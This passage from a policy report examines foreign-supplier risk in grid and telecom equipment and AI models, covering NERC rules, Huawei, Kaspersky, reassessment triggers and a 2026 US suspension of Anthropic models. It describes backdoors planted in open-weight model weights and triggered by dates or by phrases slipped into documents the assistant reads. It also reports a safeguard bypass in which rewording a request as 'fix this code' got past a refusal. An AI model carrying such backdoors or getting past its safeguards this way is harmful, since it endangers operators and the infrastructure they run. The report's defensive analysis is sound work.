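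The 100 kW threshold leaves a larger gap. A 5 kW home battery is far below it, so a manufacturer could control 600,000 of them, or 3 gigawatts, without breaking this rule. The threshold spares households from audits they could hardly manage, but a limit on the total power one company can control would address this risk more directly. That limit would apply to the manufacturer, which knows how many devices it has connected, but regulators would need a way to check the number.

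The EU has been considering similar limits. In April 2026 PV Tech's *EU is open to ‘harsh’ enforcement of cybersecurity for solar energy* reported that the Commission was examining, as part of a risk assessment, what remote access to allow in new solar projects and whether existing ones would need modification. Its source was Uri Sadot, who had taken part in the assessment and runs a company that sells solar cybersecurity. Sadot expected different rules for homes, businesses and large solar farms. PV Tech thought limits on remote access almost certain but widespread replacement of equipment unlikely.

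### North American grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding security standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid. Its standard CIP-005-7 covers remote connections to the more important control systems. A person logging in from outside must go through an intermediate computer, prove their identity in more than one way and use encryption that ends at that computer (Ferris, 2025, *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3*). The grid company must be able to see and disable active supplier sessions. For the systems that guard electronic and physical access, it must also be able to end a connection that a supplier has opened and control whether the supplier can reconnect.

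Its companion, CIP-013-2, applies to purchasing. A company needs a written plan for supply-chain risks, and a senior manager must approve it again at least every 15 months. The plan has to cover six points:

- notice from the supplier of security incidents involving its products
- cooperation in responding to those incidents
- notice when a supplier's employee should no longer have access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
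- checks that software and fixes are genuine and unaltered
- controls on remote access that the supplier initiates

NERC (2020) reworded the last point in this version to make clear that it covers all types of supplier-initiated remote access. The standard doesn't require a company to reopen existing contracts, and auditors don't judge whether the supplier keeps its promises. A grid company could therefore comply with CIP-013-2 even if an old contract gave a supplier broad access, although the technical requirements of CIP-005-7 would still apply.

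Smaller, "low-impact" sites have had weaker protection, but since April 2026 the standard CIP-003-9 has required companies to identify and be able to disable suppliers' electronic access at these sites as well, and to detect malicious traffic on it. ABS Group's *FAQs for NERC CIP-003-9 and Low Impact BES Cyber Systems* interprets such access as any non-physical way for a supplier to connect, including automated links between machines. Its definition of a supplier covers software firms and contractors as well as equipment makers.

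These rules apply equally to suppliers from every country, so an American supplier's session needs the same controls as a Chinese one. This is sensible protection against stolen passwords, since a thief can use either supplier's. But the rules suit the traditional case of a technician logging in from outside better than they suit AI products. Many connected devices open the connection themselves, and the manufacturer's server answers with data or instructions. Arguably, the supplier hasn't initiated such a connection. The same is arguably true of a call to a hosted model, because the grid company makes the call. An operator that wants to limit the supplier's retained access should list these outgoing connections whether or not the standards cover them.

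### British telecoms and American cars

Under the UK's Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022, companies that provide public telecoms networks must take appropriate and proportionate measures to be able to run them, if it becomes necessary, "without reliance on persons, equipment or stored data located outside the United Kingdom". They must also be able to identify security risks without such help. In its code of practice, which is guidance, the government asks providers to be able to keep basic UK voice, text and data connections going for a month after losing international links.

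The regulations are stricter about tools that monitor a network. Companies may not keep these tools in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or let anyone use them from there, because the tools can show how a network works and what passes through it. The rest of the requirement applies to every foreign country, so a network that couldn't run without American cloud computers would also have trouble complying.

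The regulations don't apply to electricity, but the grid company could still usefully ask the question. Product A would fail unless the company had a local forecast to fall back on. Product B would pass if its licence didn't depend on a foreign server. For Product C, the company would have to cut the connection to find out. But the wording is about location, so a foreign supplier could satisfy much of it by putting staff and computers in Britain while its head office abroad kept control.

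The American rule on connected vehicles restricts the product as well as the connection. It covers passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it wouldn't have applied to the buses tested in Norway. It targets systems that connect a car to outside networks and systems that drive it without a human. Starting with model year 2027, manufacturers may not knowingly sell cars if the software for either system comes from companies tied to China or Russia. The ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030. From model year 2027, a car maker tied to one of these countries may not sell new connected cars containing either system in the United States, even if it builds them there. Companies that use the affected systems must declare each year that they comply.

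The Commerce Department's rule exempts software that a Chinese or Russian company supplied before 17 March 2026, provided no such company maintains or alters it after that date. This removes the danger of a hostile update, but not that of a function already hidden in the code. A company from another country must also fix any flaws, which may be difficult in software it didn't write. Open-source software is exempt too, unless someone has modified it for a proprietary product without sharing the changes. A car maker that privately retrained a Chinese open-weight driving model might therefore lose that exemption, although the rule was not written with such models in mind.

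### Should limits apply only where access remains?

According to Infocom, the industry associations that wrote jointly to the CSA2 negotiators want restrictions based on a supplier's identity to apply only to hardware or software that the supplier can still access, update or influence after installation.

The main advantage of this test is that a supplier could change the result by giving up a password or letting the customer control updates, whereas it cannot change its home country's laws. The test also focuses effort on connected equipment, where a supplier could act suddenly and on many devices at once. Of the examples, it would cover Product A, whose supplier can change or stop the model at any time, and Product C until the grid company removed the manufacturer's control. It would probably not cover Product B's Chinese developer, which has no connection to the grid company's server.

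Product B also shows the test's weakness. A developer that hid a backdoor in the weights would have done so before anyone downloaded them. If a date triggered the backdoor, the developer would need no further contact. If a phrase triggered it, someone would have to get the phrase into the model's input, but might not need access to the server. The assistant reads equipment manuals and safety notices, so an attacker could put the phrase in a published notice that the grid company adds to its library.

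The result depends on what "influence" means. If it means an active connection, a backdoored model passes the test and the authority has no grounds to restrict it. If it includes behaviour planted beforehand, no open-weight model can clearly pass, because nobody can prove that a large model has no backdoor, and the test is then no use for assessing such models. The associations probably mean something closer to the first, narrower sense, since they also warn against excluding openly released models because of their country of origin.

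The test works better as a rule about connections to the developer than about safety in general. For weights with no such connection, an authority could ask what the worst output would do and whether anything would stop it. A Chinese model might then be acceptable for advising technicians but not for operating switches. This approach would restrict uses rather than developers, and would make as much sense for an American or European model. The developer's identity would still matter for the most dangerous uses, where even a small chance of a deliberate backdoor could be too much.

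A supplier that can't reach its equipment may still be the only source of spare parts, which was one of Norway's worries about Chinese buses. The associations' test wouldn't cover that dependence. An authority that adopted the test would also need to verify that access had ended. The supplier's written assurance would be poor evidence, especially if the equipment might contain an unlisted radio, so the authority should require an independent laboratory to look for remaining channels and try to use them.

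### A review of Products A, B and C

The table works through the procedure for the grid company. The channels and locations are invented, but they are typical of such products.

| Channel | Who can use it, and to do what | Decision | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: forecast requests | The supplier and its cloud company, in the US and Ireland, can read the data sent | Keep; send regional totals only, through the gateway | Inspect a full day of outgoing requests |
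| A: model changes | The supplier's engineers in the US can replace or stop the model | Cannot be removed; require 30 days' notice and rerun past days every night | Check that the nightly run detects the next announced change |
| A: support login to the company's forecasting server | Support staff in the US and India can read files and change settings | Remove; open a two-hour session when needed | Try the old password |
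| B: monthly licence check | The domestic seller can stop the product | Replace with a licence file that lasts a year | Run the product offline for 35 days |
| B: automatic fault reports | The domestic seller can read technicians' questions | Turn off | Watch for outgoing traffic |
| B: new releases | The domestic seller can change the model; the grid company installs it | Keep; test each release first | Return to the previous version |
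| C: measurements | The manufacturer's staff in its home country can read battery data | Keep, over a one-way link | Try to send a message inwards |
| C: remote commands | The same staff can charge, discharge or stop any battery | Remove | Ask the manufacturer to try to stop one battery |
| C: updates | The same staff can change any function | Hold at the gateway; install in stages | Offer the controller an altered file |
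| C: mobile modem | The manufacturer can bypass the gateway | Remove the modem from every controller | Search for radio signals from a running controller |
| C: installer's phone app | Anyone nearby with the password can change settings | Disable; use a cable during visits | Try to connect from outside the fence |

The original Chinese developer of Product B doesn't appear in the table because it has no channel. The review should still record the developer's name and how the company established that there was no connection, because otherwise the next reviewer may not know whether anyone checked.

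The supplier of Product A can always end the service, and no gateway can remove that risk. The grid company could still approve the product because planners have their own formula and several people would handle a bad forecast before it affected the grid. The company should not approve it for automatic control. The contract's data clause should state where the supplier stores the figures, how long it keeps them and whether it may train other models on them. CISA advises operators to set such terms, but the company will have few ways to check that the supplier obeys them.

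Product B could be approved only to give advice. The grid company should ask the seller to report any sign that the assistant gives unsafe advice. CISA wants AI vendors to disclose such signs as well as ordinary security flaws. Someone should also check new notices before they go into the assistant's library. This would stop an outsider from adding documents unseen, though it wouldn't reveal an unknown trigger phrase.

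Product C needs the most work. If measurements, commands and updates all travel through one encrypted connection, the grid company can't block the commands and still receive the measurements. It would have to cut the connection entirely, collect measurements itself and install updates by hand. One technician visiting one site each working day would need eight weeks to update all 400 controllers at the 40 sites. The company could manage that for routine updates and bring in more technicians for an urgent fix. The manufacturer might say that cutting the connection voids the warranty, so the company should settle the question before it signs the contract. If the sites were in Lithuania and above 100 kW, and the manufacturer were Chinese, the law would require removing the remote commands.

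If the manufacturer can still stop a battery in a test after the company has supposedly removed remote commands, the list of channels is incomplete. The company should then disconnect that model of controller from the grid, or at least run it on its fixed schedule behind the independent limiter, until engineers find the missing channel.

The review schedules should differ because the products change at different speeds. A review every six months would suit Product A, whose supplier can alter it without touching anything on site. Product B needs a review with every release and at least once a year. Product C needs one every year and whenever the manufacturer changes the hardware, because a replacement controller with the same product name might contain a new radio. A change in the supplier's ownership or in relations with its home country could bring any of these reviews forward.

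## When should a change in international relations reopen an approval?

A reassessment trigger is an event or date that requires an authority or operator to reopen an earlier approval. In 2020 Britain reversed its decision on the Chinese telecom supplier Huawei, and in 2022 Germany and Britain revised their advice on Russian software. In each case the circumstances around the products had changed, although the products were the same and nobody had found a new flaw in them.

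### Britain and Huawei

Britain had always treated Huawei as a special case. Under arrangements dating from 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the company's telecom products. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, directed its work.

On 28 January 2020 the agency accepted Huawei within limits. NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep high-risk suppliers out of the core of their networks and away from certain sites important to national security. Elsewhere in a 5G or full-fibre network, such a supplier could provide up to 35% of each type of equipment. The supplier also needed a risk-reduction plan that the agency had designed and would oversee. Only Huawei had one, and it depended on the Huawei evaluation centre in Banbury. The agency already considered Huawei high-risk because of China's intelligence law, Chinese hacking and the company's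 poor engineering, so it could later reverse its position without taking a more negative view of the Chinese government.

The decision lasted less than six months. On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its export rules so that chipmakers anywhere needed an American licence to use American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Because the Banbury centre belonged to a company under US sanctions, the rule also appeared to stop Huawei from sending the designs and software that the testers there needed to do their work.

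The agency tried to solve the Banbury problem by moving the centre into a separate company. It had no such remedy for Huawei's future products. The analysis that NCSC published in July considers four possibilities:

- Huawei could break the American rules, which it said it would not do.
- It could redesign its products around general-purpose chips. The agency doubted that Huawei could do this safely, given its engineering record.
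- It could make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. Banbury would then have had to examine new and unknown tools as well as the equipment.
- Washington could relax the sanctions, which the agency thought unlikely.

The agency therefore advised operators not to buy 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of the rule. It made a temporary exception for fibre equipment, because Nokia was the only other established supplier and depending on one company seemed even riskier. It also opposed quickly removing Huawei equipment from all fixed and mobile networks, which it thought would be more dangerous than leaving the equipment in place.

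On 14 July ministers went further on 5G, banning new Huawei equipment from the end of 2020 and ordering operators to remove existing Huawei equipment by the end of 2027, according to Baker McKenzie.

An earlier sanction also justified a review but, unlike the later one, not a reversal. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The NCSC reviewed the effects and found that Huawei had stockpiled parts and could design replacements for many others. It concluded that the evaluation centre in Banbury could probably cope with the modified products, and it still accepted Huawei in January 2020.

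### Russian software after the invasion of Ukraine

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, advised users to replace antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022) explains that antivirus software has extensive control over a computer and keeps a permanent, encrypted connection to its maker that nobody can inspect. A Russian maker could attack its customers willingly or under compulsion, or someone could break into its systems and use them for an attack without its knowledge. BSI did not ban the software, and it told users not to switch it off without a replacement because that would leave them unprotected.

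Britain's NCSC was more selective. ACCA's *Use of Russian technology products and services* reprints a March 2022 post by Ian Levy, then the agency's technical director. In 2017 the agency had advised only national security departments to avoid Russian products. In the post, Levy asked other public bodies, suppliers to critical infrastructure, organisations helping Ukraine and other likely targets to reconsider using them. Russian law already obliged companies to assist the security service, but the pressure to do so might increase in wartime. Levy had no evidence that Russia planned to misuse commercial products, but thought it prudent to prepare for the possibility.

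Levy left each organisation to decide whether to remove Russian products at once, wait for the contract to end, wait for a further political event or accept the risk. He warned that hurriedly replacing a deeply embedded product could cause the damage the organisation feared. He said most individuals could safely keep using Kaspersky unless sanctions stopped its updates. Italy told its public authorities to replace Russian antivirus software, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns Organizations About Use of Russian Computer Technology* (2022).

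Kaspersky objected that the German decision did not rest on a technical assessment of its products. Silicon UK's *Germany’s Cyber Agency BSI Warns Against Kaspersky AV* reports that the company had moved its data processing to Switzerland in 2018. Its German subsidiary asked a court in Cologne to stop the warning, but lost on 1 April and lost its appeal in Münster on 28 April. The appeal judges found the warning proportionate and not politically motivated, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruking*. German law requires signs that a security gap makes a product dangerous before such a warning can be issued. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* reports that the judges considered antivirus programs to have such gaps already, so BSI did not have to find a particular fault in Kaspersky's. In June the Constitutional Court declined to hear the case because Kaspersky had not used all its other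 legal remedies.

German law now requires BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger. In January 2026 Kaspersky demanded that BSI remove its warning about the company. Writing for Kaspersky in *Kaspersky-Warnung*, Michels says that four years had passed without an incident that confirmed BSI's fears, and lists several new audits. Michels also quotes minutes of a December 2025 BSI leadership meeting in which one official argues that withdrawing the warning would needlessly raise doubts and that the facts had not changed. An interested party selected these passages from the file, but they suggest that BSI was partly concerned with how a withdrawal would look.

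BSI kept the warning and said the reasons for it still applied, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*. By February 2026 Kaspersky had not started a full court case, so judges had examined the warning only in urgent proceedings.

Four years without a known incident are weak evidence of what Kaspersky would do under orders from the Russian government, because it may never have received any. The audits better support the claim that outsiders cannot easily tamper with its updates. Neither resolves BSI's concern about what the Russian state could compel the company to do. But if no evidence Kaspersky can produce would be enough, the review is a formality, and BSI ought to explain what would end the warning.

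### Two ways for the risk to rise

The American sanctions affected Huawei's ability to deliver products that Britain could check. The war made it more likely that the Russian state would put pressure on Kaspersky. A simple formula separates the two:

yearly risk = chance that the supplier turns on its customers × chance that checks miss it

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a supplier sends something harmful, and that checks miss it 10% of the time. The yearly risk of something harmful getting through is then 0.01%. If a war makes the supplier ten times as likely to send something harmful, that risk rises to 0.1%. If sanctions instead make the product impossible to check, the risk also rises to 0.1%, even though the supplier is no more hostile. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain.

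When sanctions have stopped the testing, a new way to test the product can restore the approval. But after a war begins, repeating the old tests achieves little because the product hasn't changed, so the operator has to reduce the supplier's access or prepare to do without the supplier.

Changes in international relations also differ in which equipment they affect. Britain's technical concern was mainly about Huawei's future, redesigned equipment, so operators could keep running what they already had. Kaspersky had a connection to every installed copy, so the German problem was immediate. An operator should therefore ask whether an event affects future deliveries, products already in use or both.

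### Dates, events and standing powers

The law can require or allow a reassessment on a fixed date, after a named event, or whenever an official sees a need.

A fixed review date is the simplest trigger. The US Department of Homeland Security's July 2026 order against DeepSeek requires the department's head to review it within one year and every year after that, as ExecutiveGov (2026) reports. The German six-month rule works similarly. Both rules reopen restrictions, but an approval can have an expiry date too. The main advantage is that someone has to justify the decision again even if nothing dramatic has happened. The disadvantage is delay. If an important event is equally likely on any day of the year, a yearly review will come six months after it on average.

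Under Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act, an operator has to notify the government before making a material change to a plan it has filed, according to the Cabinet Office's *System for Ensuring Stable Provision of Specified Essential Infrastructure Services* (2025). Material changes, which start a new screening, include a supplier's move to another country and a change in the country of manufacture. The operator can report some other changes afterwards, such as a new shareholder with at least 25% of the supplier's voting rights.

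These duties shrink once the equipment is running. The operator then reports certain changes to the equipment's components, and files a new plan only if a change amounts to installing new equipment. The sale of the main supplier to a foreign owner doesn't appear among the changes it must report at that stage. This is a serious gap for a product like the battery controllers (Product C), whose manufacturer can still send updates years later. For important maintenance contracts, however, the operator has to keep reporting changes until the contract ends.

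A standing power can fill such gaps. Under Article 55 of the act, in the English version published by Japanese Law Translation, the minister for a sector can act after approving a plan. The minister must find that someone outside Japan is using the equipment to disrupt the service, or is highly likely to do so because of "a shift in the international situation" or other changed circumstances. The procedure then has four steps:

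1. The minister consults the Prime Minister and other relevant ministers.
2. The minister recommends a measure to the operator, such as an inspection or a change of maintenance contractor.
3. The operator has ten days to accept, or to refuse and give its reasons.
4. If the operator refuses without good reason or doesn't answer, the minister can order it to comply.

Japan's power covers events that nobody thought to list. The recommendation goes to the operator, so the minister does not have to label a foreign company in public. However, the article doesn't oblige anyone to look for such events, and "highly likely" is a demanding standard. Levy's 2022 advice would probably not have met it, since he had no evidence of Russian intent. A power like Japan's works best alongside a list of events that require at least a brief check.

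### A list of reassessment triggers

The table gives seven events that should reopen an approval. They apply to suppliers from any country.

| Reassessment trigger | Why it matters | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New home-state law | The government may gain a power to demand data, help or silence | Whether the law covers this supplier, and what the supplier could do if ordered |
| Change of ownership | Someone else may now control the supplier's staff and updates | Who can appoint managers and approve updates |
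| Sanctions or export controls | The supplier may lose parts, cloud services or permission to serve the operator | Spare parts, future versions and whether testing can continue |
| Armed conflict | The supplier's government may have more reason to use its access | Whether the operator's country is a likely target, and which channels are open |
| Official attribution of an attack | A government has publicly blamed a state for hacking, which may reveal its targets and methods | Whether the same method would work on this product |
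| Changed update route | New people, computers or countries may now stand between the supplier and the product | Who runs the new route, and whether the operator can still block it |
| Major new model version | Earlier tests may no longer describe the product | Whether the operator's own tests give similar results |

An operator couldn't carry out a full review every time one of the seven events occurred. Suppose a grid company has 40 foreign products, and each event affects each product once every four years on average. That makes 40 × 7 ÷ 4 = 70 reviews a year. If each review took an engineer ten working days, the company would need more than three full-time engineers. If it began with a one-day check and only one check in ten led to a full review, the work would fall from 700 working days a year to 140.

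The one-day check should test the assumptions behind the original approval. If the company approved Product C because it could hold back every update at its own gateway, the reviewer can start by checking whether it still can. If the approval records only "low risk", the next reviewer has no assumptions to compare with the new situation.

Attribution is not a fully reliable trigger for reopening an approval, because governments may take months to blame a state publicly and sometimes have diplomatic reasons to wait or stay silent. The operator should act on technical warnings about an attack when they arrive, even if no one has named the attacker.

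### An assessment within 72 hours

New model versions may be the most frequent reason to reopen an approval. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants the US government to publish an assessment of each major new Chinese version within 72 hours. Its June 2026 report, *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. According to a translated summary on the Chinese website Huxiu, the Commerce Department would carry out the assessments, checking for weaknesses such as jailbreaking and agent hijacking, while CISA would issue alerts and a dedicated centre would share threat intelligence.

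A quick report would help companies that adopt a new model in its first week. Three days is probably enough time to run automated benchmarks and known attacks, but not enough for specialists to develop new attacks for the model. Such attacks were far more successful than standard ones in CAISI's hijacking experiment. The first report should state what the testers have not tried and when a fuller report will follow. Otherwise, buyers may assume the model is secure because a quick test found no problems.

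The 72-hour clock suits governments better than operators. A new version of a Chinese model affects the maintenance assistant (Product B) only when the domestic seller builds a release on it and the grid company installs that release, perhaps months later. The American supplier of the hosted forecaster (Product A) could replace its model overnight, but the proposal covers only Chinese releases. Operators in Europe would need the same service for both Chinese and American models.

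### One crisis and three products

In an invented crisis, suppose that the manufacturer of Product C is Chinese, like the original developer of Product B's model.

- Day 1: Chinese forces clash with those of a neighbouring country that the EU supports.
- Day 3: Washington imposes sanctions on Product C's manufacturer and warns that the manufacturer's customers may lose access to American AI services.
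- Day 8: European governments blame Chinese intelligence for an attack on a port.
- Day 12: An American cloud company drops the manufacturer, which moves its update server from Germany to China.
- Day 20: The Chinese developer publishes a new version of the model behind Product B.

The approval for Product C reopens on day 1, because the controllers can act on the grid and the manufacturer's government may now have a reason to interfere. That day, engineers stop releasing updates to the controllers and confirm that remote commands are still blocked. They can easily undo both steps. Because the pause on updates also delays security fixes, it should end after 14 days unless a senior manager renews it in writing.

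The sanctions raise the same problem Britain faced with Huawei. The 400 installed controllers haven't changed, but replacements may contain hastily substituted chips. The company should count its spare parts within a week and treat any redesigned controller as a new product. On day 8 it should ask how the attackers entered the port. If they came through a supplier's update, Product C should switch to its fixed charging schedule with no outside connection. If they used a stolen office password, the attack provides little evidence about the controllers. The new server on day 12 needs its own approval before the gateway accepts anything from it.

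Product A's approval reopens on day 3, even though its supplier is American and has done nothing wrong. The grid company is one of the manufacturer's customers, so it could lose the forecasts. The sudden suspension of two American models in June 2026 suggests this could happen without warning. Within 24 hours, planners should run their fallback forecast alongside the supplier's and check that they could work from the fallback alone. The supplier's access to data hasn't changed, so that part of the approval can wait for its normal review.

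Product B's approval also reopens on day 1, but less urgently. Its Chinese developer still can't reach the server, but if the model contains a backdoor, someone may now have more reason to activate it. Within a week, the company should confirm that the server is still isolated and that someone is checking new documents before adding them. Until the crisis passes, a second engineer should check any switching advice. The company doesn't need to act on the new version published on day 20 until the domestic seller uses it.

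| Product | Event that reopens the approval | First step | Deadline for full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: battery controllers | Armed conflict, day 1 | Same day: hold updates and test the block on commands | Day 15 |
| A: hosted forecaster | Threatened export controls, day 3 | Within 24 hours: produce a local forecast in parallel | Day 17, for continuity of service only |
| B: maintenance assistant | Armed conflict, day 1 | Within a week: confirm isolation and check new documents | Day 31 |

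None of the three approvals has to end. The deadlines depend on how quickly each product could cause harm, so an American product has an earlier deadline than one built on a Chinese model.

### Security or trade policy?

Critics of political triggers fear that governments will use them to disguise trade policy as security, and that the supplier's home country will retaliate. Fear of Chinese reprisals reportedly helped persuade EU member states to drop country designation in November.

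The British case gives this objection some support. Fortune (2020) recounts a newspaper report that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had already told officials to plan for Huawei's removal. The NCSC announced its review the next day. Fortune also attributes the change of course to a tougher American stance and, citing at least one analyst, to the pandemic. The NCSC predicted that the US government would keep adjusting its sanctions until they worked. If foreign sanctions automatically ended approvals, one country's trade officials could decide what another country's operators may buy.

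Proposals for testing can also come from mixed motives. An August article by the CNAS report's author argued for building up evidence on Chinese models while the United States takes "direct action to degrade China's AI developers" (CNAS (2026)). Huxiu's introduction to the translation calls the report part of a campaign to suppress China. Even an accurate assessment would look like a trade weapon if the government that made it were openly trying to weaken the companies it assessed.

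Defenders of political triggers reply that written criteria and expiry dates limit the abuse. The NCSC published both its criteria and its reasoning in 2020. The criteria include a supplier's engineering quality, its past behaviour, its ability to keep supplying and the influence of its home state. They name no country, and the agency told operators not to assume that every high-risk supplier is Chinese. In its reasoning, the agency identified a specific problem with testing, which outsiders could examine. It also defended Huawei's existing equipment and made an exception for fibre, which would be unlikely in an analysis written only to justify a ban. The EU has less protection against abuse, since RUSI argues that it still has no clear definition of a high-risk supplier, according to SC Media UK.

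Written criteria help only if authorities also apply them to suppliers from friendly countries. The CNAS report describes American operations against Iran in 2026, in which the military reportedly used Anthropic's models to help select targets. If any armed conflict reopened approvals, European operators would have had to review their American products that year. A narrower criterion, such as a conflict that makes the operator's country a likely target, would avoid most of those reviews without exempting friendly countries. It would also spare a Chinese supplier a review when China was in a dispute that didn't involve Europe.

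Expiry dates have a weaker record. The German rule made BSI reconsider its warning, but BSI was judging its own decision and left the warning in place. It would be a stronger check to have an independent reviewer, or to publish with the original decision the evidence that would reverse it. For Kaspersky, that evidence might be an end to the war or a version of its software whose updates customers could inspect before installing them.

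Reopening an approval works best when the rules separate it from restricting a supplier. An event abroad can justify a one-day check of any product, but a restriction should require a further finding about the product itself, such as that the supplier can stop it remotely or that nobody can test its next version. Most checks would then end without any public accusation, which gives a foreign government less to retaliate against. However, outsiders can't see whether an unpublicized review was fair, so an authority should publish its reasons whenever it restricts a supplier.

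## What happens when a foreign government cuts off an AI model?

Reopening an approval after a political event helps only if the operator has time to act. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had no warning when a US order led the company to switch off its two newest models.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

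The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time (11:21 p.m. in central Europe) on Friday, 12 June. It required a licence, effective immediately, before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

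Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that its other models would keep working. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8, open Fable 5 sessions ended in an error, and requests that other companies' software sent to Fable 5 failed. Customers who bought access through large cloud companies lost the suspended models at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, as Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey explain in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

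The two sides still disagree about whether the order was necessary. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that the model refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that weaker models could find the same flaws. American and British officials had both tested Fable 5 before its release, so a customer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to expect a shutdown.

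On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown reports that Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. Customers of the big cloud platforms waited longer. Later in July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review, a legal publication.

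When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless programming requests more often than before, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

### No documented harm to infrastructure

No published account of the shutdown names an electricity, water or transport operator whose service suffered. The nearest thing to evidence is a claim by Neehar Pathare, head of the Indian security company 63SATS Cybertech, in Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*. Pathare says that Indian banks and financial technology companies had to return to older tools, so fixing a flaw would take weeks instead of hours. Pathare names no bank and gives no measurements, and 63SATS sells security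 services.

Security specialists disagreed about how much defenders had lost. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 of them demanded that Washington reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders. But BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that experts had been telling companies with operational technology that they didn't need Mythos. Both views can be right, because a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software loses a good tool, while a water company with unpatched computers has more urgent work.

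The lack of documented harm is weak evidence about the next case. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and the European Union had gained access to Mythos only that month, according to Infostart's *Nemzetbiztonsági veszélyt jelent egy népszerű AI* (2026). Hardly anyone could have come to depend on either model. A control room that had used a model for two years would find its loss much harder to cope with.

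### Why no public rule appeared

According to Mayer Brown, the first letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it tell a company that it needs a licence if a product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

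The department published no rule because it used an "is informed" letter, which binds only the company that receives it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the delay of public comment (Rozenshtein (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global (2026)).

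The National Law Review notes that a similar letter in April 2025 stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and that the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors. The department reversed its position that July, again without publishing anything. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says the bureau is using such letters more often.

It is less clear whether the method is lawful for a hosted model, which foreigners use without receiving a copy. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, also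 asked whether the department had skipped a public notice that the 2018 act requires. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lifting the controls may have left the court with nothing to decide, in which case the department could use the same argument again.

A broader export control is also still in the regulations. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the Trump administration rescinded this rule, but according to the National Law Review, officials only announced that they would stop enforcing it and never removed the text. If they enforced it again, it could affect American suppliers that want to run their models in European data centres, because they would first have to export the weights.

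### China's draft limits

China is preparing its own restrictions. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce announced plans to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. The plan was still a draft when Ding and Anderson described it on 17 November.

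Chinese developers have already changed what they release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so customers cannot download the full version. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but only after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

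The draft probably doesn't explain all of this. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministry announced its plan, and Alibaba may earn more from a model that customers have to rent. The reason hardly matters to an operator. The Chinese developer could stop publishing new weights without any government order, leaving the domestic firm behind the maintenance assistant (Product B) without them.

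The American letter stopped a running service overnight. The Chinese plan, at least as Ding and Anderson describe it, would mainly limit what developers may release in future, and because it was published as a draft, foreign users have some time to prepare.

### What keeps working

Downloaded weights keep working after a cut-off, unlike a hosted model such as the demand forecaster (Product A). Three months before the June shutdown, Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that whoever holds the weights no longer depends on the supplier's policies or finances. This is true of the weights themselves, but the software that runs them still needs security fixes, and the model slowly falls behind newer ones. Product B's seller could supply the fixes, but not a better underlying model.

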